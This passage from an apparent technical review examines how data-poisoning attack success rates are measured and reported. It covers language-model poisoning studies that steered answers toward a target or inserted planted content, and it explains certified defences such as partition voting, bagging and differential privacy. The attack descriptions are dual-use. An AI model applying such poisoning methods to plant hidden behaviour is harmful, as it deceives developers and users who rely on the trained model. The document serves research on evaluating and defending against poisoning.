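With only one run per combination, readers can't tell how much of this variation comes from the seed rather than the model and target. Qwen3-14B may be hard to poison in favour of Catholicism, or another seed might have given 60%. Asking more questions wouldn't help, since the answers would come from the same trained model. Repeating even a few combinations with new seeds would give an idea of how large the seed's effect is.

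Draganov and colleagues write that computing costs limited their significance tests to results pooled across runs, 32 without a defence and 96 with one. Such a test can show that poisoning raises the average rate across conditions, but it can't give a success probability for any one condition.

Pooling is still useful when single results are noisy. One defence paraphrased every training answer. With this defence, GPT-4.1 mini named the United Kingdom in 52% of answers, compared with 36% when the researchers only removed a random tenth of the data. The difference is eight answers out of 50, or about 1.6 standard errors before allowing for variation between seeds, so it is weak evidence that the defence helped the attacker. Averaged over all four targets, the rate fell from 60% to 33%. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from this defence as marginal, which seems too weak for a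 fall of almost half, although the attack clearly survived.

### When the learning rate decides

Besides the seed, an attacker usually doesn't know the settings the developer chooses, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, poisoned language models so that they would insert planted content into their answers on one type of task. They counted an attack as successful if the content appeared in at least 60% of 90 answers, three for each of 30 prompts.

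In one experiment, they fine-tuned all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model in 72 runs, half at a learning rate of 0.000005 and half at twice that rate. The attack succeeded in 16 of the 36 runs at the higher rate and in none at the lower rate.

The comparison between learning rates is convincing despite the small numbers, because each combination of task, type of content, budget and seed was run at both rates. In 16 of the 36 pairs, only the attack at the higher rate succeeded, and no pair had the opposite result. If the learning rate made no difference, the chance of all 16 going this way would be about 1 in 65,000.

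A success probability over seeds therefore holds only for the settings used to measure it. An attacker who considers the two learning rates equally likely should expect an average success rate of about 22% over these conditions, not 44%. If he doesn't know the developer's settings at all, his success probability depends on how likely each setting is, which can't be learned by repeating runs at one setting.

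The number of successes also depended on the threshold. In their main experiment, Sun and colleagues poisoned 108 models with a fine-tuning method that needs less compute, and 53 attacks succeeded. The median share of answers with the planted content was 59%, just below the 60% threshold, so small changes in the test could move many attacks across it. Raising the output limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens increased the number of successes to 60, while rewording the instructions in the prompts reduced it to 36.

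Seeds seem to have mattered less here than in the pretraining experiments. For 18 of the attacks, Sun and colleagues trained a second model with a new seed and sampled the answers twice. Every combination of training seed and sampling seed gave 11 or 12 successes. One possible reason is that fine-tuning always starts from the same pretrained weights, so the seed affects less.

Even so, results for a single attack could depend on the seed. In another test, the researchers modified the poison for eight attacks and trained with three seeds. The modification strengthened seven attacks with the first seed and all eight with the third, but with the second it strengthened four and weakened four. With the second seed alone, the modification would have appeared to have no consistent effect.

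### What to report with a success rate

The five studies use the term "attack success rate" for quite different quantities.

| Study | Models trained per condition | Test of each model | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 8 | one prediction on the target | the attacker's chosen class |
| Souly and colleagues | 3 | 300 prompts | average perplexity rises by more than 50 |
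| Hu and colleagues | 3, or 1 at small budgets | 32 outputs for each of about 1,000 prompts | the command in at least one of 32 outputs |
| Draganov and colleagues | apparently 1 | 50 questions | no threshold; share of answers naming the target |
| Sun and colleagues | 1 in the main experiment | 3 outputs for each of 30 prompts | planted content in at least 54 of 90 answers |

A reader can interpret such a rate only if the experimenters supply five pieces of information:

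- **Seeds:** how many models they trained for each condition, what changed from one run to the next, and whether the poison stayed the same.
- **Targets:** how they chose the inputs or prompts, and how the results vary between them.
- **Outputs per prompt:** how many they drew, with the single-output rate beside any one-in-k rate and the same measure for clean models and harmless prompts.
- **Threshold:** what counts as success, fixed before the experiment, and how many results lie close to it.
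- **Interval:** a confidence bound whose sample size is the number of independent runs of the kind that the claim is about. For a claim about new seeds, that is the number of trained models.

The last item is possible even when each model yields a percentage and nobody has set a threshold in advance. If all n models come from independent seeds, then with 95% confidence at least a fraction 0.05^(1/n) of all seeds would do at least as well as the worst of the n models. For the largest models of Hu and colleagues, this means, with 95% confidence, that at least 37% of seeds give a model that produces the command at least once in 32 outputs on at least 87.9% of the test prompts.

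## Worst-case certificates and what their probabilities mean

An attacker claims that some poison set within his budget causes the bad event, while a certificate is a claim that none does. For a deterministic learner with a fixed training set and input, exactly one of these claims is true at each budget. If r* is the smallest number of changes that alters the prediction, every successful attack gives an upper bound on r* and every certificate gives a lower bound.

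One successful run proves that an attack exists, but nobody can run every possible attack, so a certificate needs a proof about the learner. Some certificates always hold, while others come with a probability. That probability may describe the chance that the defender's estimate is wrong or the learner's random choices. The two are easy to confuse because both often appear as a small percentage next to an attack budget.

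### A vote among separate models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses the kind of vote described earlier to build a certificate for neural networks. It assigns the examples to parts by a hash of their content and trains one network on each part. Adding or deleting an example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote.

Let v₁ be the number of votes for the winning class and v₂ the number for the runner-up. No attack with at most

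⌊ (v₁ − v₂ − t) / 2 ⌋

insertions and deletions can alter the result, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The number t comes from the tie rule, by which the class with the lower number wins. It is 1 if the runner-up has the lower number and 0 otherwise.

Suppose there are 250 parts, and the vote is 160 to 60, with the other 30 votes spread over other classes. At worst, 50 insertions or deletions can tie the vote at 110 each. If the original winner has the lower class number, it wins the tie, and the certificate is 50. Otherwise, the runner-up wins the tie, and the certificate is 49.

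An altered example counts as one deletion and one insertion, because the new version may belong to a different part. The same vote of 160 to 60 therefore withstands only 25 altered examples, or 24 if the tie rule favours the runner-up. Fifty altered examples could change 100 votes and reverse the result to 60 to 160.

This certificate has no failure probability δ because the set of training examples determines the prediction. Levine and Feizi ensure this by sorting the examples in each part before training and using the part's number as the random seed. The certificate holds even if the attacker knows the seeds, the hash function and the whole data set.

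A developer often has only a data set that may already be poisoned. The certificate still applies, because the distance between two data sets is the same in both directions. If the vote on the poisoned data set is 160 to 60 and the attacker made at most 49 insertions and deletions, the clean data set would have given the same prediction.

The certificate also applies to backdoors if the developer computes it for the input containing the trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this assumes the trigger alone would not fool a model trained on clean data.

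### The cost in accuracy

The table shows the trade-off between the number of votes and the accuracy of each network in Levine and Feizi's results for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The median certificate is the number of insertions and deletions at which half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified.

| Data | Parts | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
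|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

The handwritten digits are so easy to classify that networks trained on 20 pictures each can outvote hundreds of poisoned networks. On CIFAR-10, a margin as wide as 160 votes to 60 would be exceptional. The best median certificate on CIFAR-10 is nine insertions or deletions, which covers four altered pictures out of 50,000, because altering a picture counts as one deletion and one insertion.

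Certificates are much larger if the attacker can change only labels. Each network can then learn general features from all the pictures without their labels, and uses labels only from its own part of the training data. With 1,000 parts, this version classified 89.0% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly and had a median certificate of 392 flipped labels. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker can also change the pictures.

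*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by using each example to train several networks, in a way that keeps the certificate deterministic.

### Exact certificates for one training run

A vote replaces the developer's usual learner with a different, often less accurate one. Sosnin and colleagues instead certify ordinary gradient training. They write the attacker's possible changes, every training step and the final test as one mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Its solution is the worst attack within the budget.

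Any poison set the solver finds is a working attack, so the damage it causes is a lower bound on the worst case. The solver also computes an upper bound on the damage any attack can cause, and this bound is a certificate. When the two bounds are equal, the attack is the best possible one and the certificate is exact.

The result applies to one seed, so a developer who trains again with a new seed needs a new certificate. The calculation also assumes that each poisoned example has the same position in the training order as the example it replaces.

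The models are also very small, with a single linear layer and training sets of 80 to 320 examples. On an artificial data set with 100 training points, the solver proved its answer optimal within an hour for up to five flipped labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. With six or more flips, the solver still gave a valid upper limit, but it could not prove that any attack reached it.

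### Certificates from estimated votes

Bagging is an older voting method in which each model trains on a random subsample of the data, so the same example can influence several models. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) derived a certificate for bagging. They consider an ideal vote over all possible subsamples, in which the winning class gets a share p₁ and the runner-up gets a share p₂.

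If the attacker alters r of n examples, a subsample of s random draws misses all of them with probability (1 − r/n)^s. The winner can lose at most the votes of the other subsamples, and the runner-up can gain at most the same share. The prediction therefore stays the same if

p₁ − p₂ > 2 · ( 1 − (1 − r/n)^s ).

With 60,000 examples, subsamples of 100, and a vote of 80% to 20%, the certificate covers 213 altered examples. It covers 282 insertions if the attacker can only insert examples, because the attacker cannot remove genuine ones. If the attacker can only delete examples, every remaining one is genuine, and the certificate covers 547 deletions.

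Nobody can train a model on every subsample, so the defender has to estimate p₁ and p₂. Jia and colleagues train 1,000 models and use the same exact binomial bounds that are used for attack success rates. They set α, the allowed chance of an error, to 0.1% for all 10,000 test images together. With ten classes, there are 100,000 bounds, so by the union bound each can have an error probability of at most one in 100 million.

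This lowers the bound only a little. If 900 of the 1,000 models vote for a class, the lower bound on its true share is about 83.8%, compared with about 87.3% for a single picture and α = 5%.

### What α = 0.1% means

The 0.1% is the chance, for one fixed training set, that the defender draws subsamples so misleading that at least one of the 10,000 certificates is wrong. It does not depend on the attacker, and it is not the attacker's chance of success against a certified prediction. If the estimates are right, every attack within the budget fails against the ideal vote, but if an estimate is wrong, the certificate may be too large and an attack within it could be certain to succeed.

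*A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) extends the certificate to other ways of choosing subsamples, such as drawing without replacement or including each example independently with a fixed probability. Its α applies to each input separately. At α = 0.1%, up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be wrong on average, whereas the procedure of Jia and colleagues limits the chance of any of them being wrong to 0.1%.

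Chen and colleagues describe their certificates for ordinary bagging as tighter than the earlier ones. The new certificates remove two rounding terms, each smaller than 1/n^s, which is below 10⁻⁴⁷⁷ in the example above, so the difference is negligible.

A more serious limitation is that the certificate covers the ideal vote, while the developer deploys a finite one. In the example, altering 213 training examples could bring the ideal vote down to 50.07% against 49.93%. The right class still wins, as the certificate guarantees. But if the developer trains 1,000 new models on the poisoned data, the right class fails to get a majority about 49% of the time. If the developer reruns the certification procedure on the poisoned data, it would normally abstain, which shows the developer that the vote is too close.

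The certificate also doesn't cover an attacker who sees the 1,000 subsamples before choosing the poison. An average example appears in fewer than two of them, but a few appear in eight or more. If one altered example can change the vote of any model trained on it, the attacker could overturn a vote of 800 to 200 by altering about 50 well-chosen examples. In a partition vote, each example can affect only one model, because it belongs to exactly one part.

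### Certificates from the learner's coins

Differential privacy gives the other kind of probability. A learner is ε-differentially private if changing one record multiplies the probability of any set of trained models by at most e^ε. It does this by adding random noise during or after training. The noise is meant to hide whether a particular person's record was in the data, but it also limits what an attacker can do by changing a few records.

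Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, reach a poisoned data set from the clean one in k steps, each of which changes one record. The factor e^ε applies at every step, so for any bad event

Pr[ bad event after k changes ] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[ bad event on clean data ].

Suppose a bank uses a private learner with ε = 0.1, and it approves an undeserving applicant in 1% of training runs. Changing ten records can raise the chance of approval to at most 1% times e, or about 2.7%.

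| Changed records | Highest possible chance of approval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 7.4% |
| 30 | 20% |
| 40 | 55% |

The bound is practically useless beyond about 46 changes. This limit is the same for a file of 1,000 records and a file of a million, although a bank with more data can usually use a smaller ε without losing much accuracy.

For events that are already likely, applying the same argument to their opposite gives a more useful bound. The chance that the bad event does not happen can shrink by at most a factor of e^(kε). If the applicant starts with a 50% chance, the first bound gives a meaningless 136% after ten changes, while the second gives 82%.

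The 2.7% is an upper limit on the attacker's probability of success, taken over noise that the bank draws after he has chosen his poison. If the bank retrains 50 times on the poisoned file with fresh noise, the chance that at least one model approves him could be as high as 75%. With a correct bagging certificate, retraining would not help him against the ideal vote.

Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the data, the learner and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise itself, so the seed must be private. If the attacker sees the noise, changing a single record might be enough to get the model he wants.

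Many practical methods satisfy only a weaker form of differential privacy, which allows a small extra probability for each changed record. If this is 0.001% per record, it adds only about 0.016 percentage points to the ceiling after ten changes. However, it may let the attacker cause events that never happen on clean data. The strict definition rules this out for any number of changes, because it caps an event's probability at a multiple of its probability on clean data, which is zero for these events.

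The exponential factor, e^(kε), makes these certificates small compared with those from voting. Jia and colleagues compared the two on handwritten 1s and 7s. Against 50 altered examples, bagging had a certified accuracy of 96.95%, while a private learner with ε = 0.3, for which e^(kε) is about 3.3 million, had a certified accuracy of zero.

### One data set or an average over many

The certificates so far apply to the developer's training set. Earlier work used "certified" differently. The 2017 "certified defence" of Steinhardt and colleagues discards outliers, trains on the rest, and bounds the model's average loss when an attacker adds examples. The bound is approximate and depends on the assumptions described at the start.

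A bound on the average loss does not protect against targeted poisoning. An attacker who makes a model wrongly approve one loan applicant in 10,000 can succeed while hardly changing the average loss. Levine and Feizi therefore distinguish guarantees about overall accuracy from guarantees about a particular input. The table also separates what is random from what the guarantee covers.

| Guarantee | What is random | What it covers |
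|---|---|---|
| Partition vote | nothing | one training set and one input |
| Mixed-integer program | nothing, once the seed is fixed | one training set and a fixed test |
| Bagging | the defender's subsamples | one training set and all certified inputs together |
| Differential privacy | the learner's noise | every training set and every bad event |
| Loss bound of 2017 | the clean data | average loss, under assumptions |

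Certified accuracy is an average. In Levine and Feizi's experiments, it is the share of test pictures that the vote classifies correctly and certifies at a given budget, and it holds even if the attacker prepares separate poison for each picture. A certified accuracy of 50% guarantees nothing about a particular picture, but the developer can look up that picture's own certificate. Extending the figure to future pictures requires treating the 10,000 test pictures as a random sample, which adds a standard error of about half a percentage point.

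### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit on how large a certificate even the best possible defence could achieve, based on how much data the task needs. Suppose that even the most efficient learner needs m clean examples to predict a certain input correctly with some fixed probability, such as 80%. The conjecture is that, for that input, no learner with n training examples can tolerate more than n/m insertions and deletions, up to a constant factor.

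Under the conjecture, every learner has an attack that makes the correct prediction no more likely than a random guess. The learner would then be wrong at least 90% of the time with ten classes, but possibly only half the time with two. These error rates are averages over clean data sets and the learner's randomness, and the limit on changes likewise applies to the average number. On a particular data set, the attacker may need more changes than this limit or may fail.

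Wang and colleagues restrict the conjecture to a set of plausible learners for each task, because a learner that ignores the data and always returns the right label would otherwise be a counterexample.

One case they prove is a simple matching problem with k types of input and k labels, where each type has its own label. A learner needs on the order of k examples to find out which label belongs to the target's type. The attacker swaps the correct label with another one throughout the file, which alters about 2n/k of the n examples. A plausible learner has to treat the labels alike, so it now gives the correct label the probability it used to give the other one. The attacker can reduce the probability of a correct prediction to at most 1/k by choosing the label that the learner was least likely to predict.

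They also prove the conjecture for a task where the learner must memorise an unrelated label for every input, and for classes that form Gaussian clouds of equal width. All the proofs use the idea behind the two target concepts in the section on averaging arguments. If two possible data sources differ only slightly, a learner needs many examples to tell them apart, and an attacker can make one look like the other with few changes.

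Partition voting comes within a constant factor of the conjectured limit. Suppose a network needs 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images to classify a given test image correctly 70% of the time, and it predicts the runner-up class 20% of the time. The 50,000 training images then divide into 50 parts, and the vote is about 35 to 10. The certificate covers 12 insertions or deletions, while the formula n/m gives 50. If the conjecture is true, better defences must come mainly from learners that need less data.

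Wang and colleagues tried this by adding automatically distorted copies of the training pictures. Their networks needed only about half as many CIFAR-10 pictures for the same accuracy, so the researchers could split the data into more parts. The certificates roughly doubled at similar accuracy, and more than tripled on a collection of German traffic signs. These results fit the conjecture but do not test its main claim, that no other defence could do much better.

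As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a general proof of the conjecture or a counterexample. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) treats it as proved only in special cases. The paper also argues that extending the conjecture from a single input to overall accuracy would overestimate the effect of attacks, because a poison set that works for one input may be useless for another. The optimal error rate of order ηd described earlier is a similar result that has been proved, but it holds for the worst distribution, while the conjecture is about the task at hand.

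### How attacks and certificates limit each other

A proven attack limits every certificate for the same learner. For example, if a deterministic learner trained on 10,000 examples gets a certain target wrong on 5% of clean data sets, then by the concentration theorem, some set of 275 replacements causes the error on at least 99% of clean data sets. No method can therefore certify the correct prediction against 275 replacements on more than 1% of clean data sets. This limit also applies to partition voting, because it is a deterministic learner.

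By the same argument, if more than 1% of clean data sets have such a certificate, the learner must get the target wrong on fewer than 5% of all clean data sets. A certificate on a single data set is not enough for this conclusion, because that data set might be unusually far from any on which the learner gets the target wrong.

The absence of a certificate does not show that an attack would succeed. Partition voting counts a vote as lost as soon as the attacker changes any data in that part, although one bad picture among 1,000 may not change a network's prediction. Jia and colleagues prove that their bagging certificate is the largest possible if one assumes nothing about how the individual models learn. Some learner would therefore fail just beyond it, but the developer's own learner may be much more robust. In all of Sosnin and colleagues' experiments, older methods that follow training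 with rough bounds were so cautious that they certified an accuracy of 0%, even where the exact calculation found that the model kept much of its accuracy.

Failed attacks don't prove that a learner is safe, because a stronger attack may succeed. Ma and colleagues attacked differentially private learners and did less damage than their theorem allows. They suggest that differential privacy may protect better than the theorem guarantees, but part of the difference could also be because their attacks weren't the strongest possible.

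It is therefore unknown whether attacks can succeed at sizes between the largest certificate and the smallest successful attack, and this range can be wide. On CIFAR-10, the median certificate covers four altered images, while Xu and colleagues altered about 500 in their main experiments and sometimes succeeded with about 50.

The certificate applies to a vote among 50 networks and the attack to a single network trained on all the data, so these numbers do not bound the same threshold. To test how tight the certificate is, an experimenter would have to attack the voting learner itself, with the same target and the same way of counting changes. An attack that overturned the vote with ten insertions would show that a certificate of nine is exact. If the best attack found needed 200, the true threshold could be anywhere from ten to 200.
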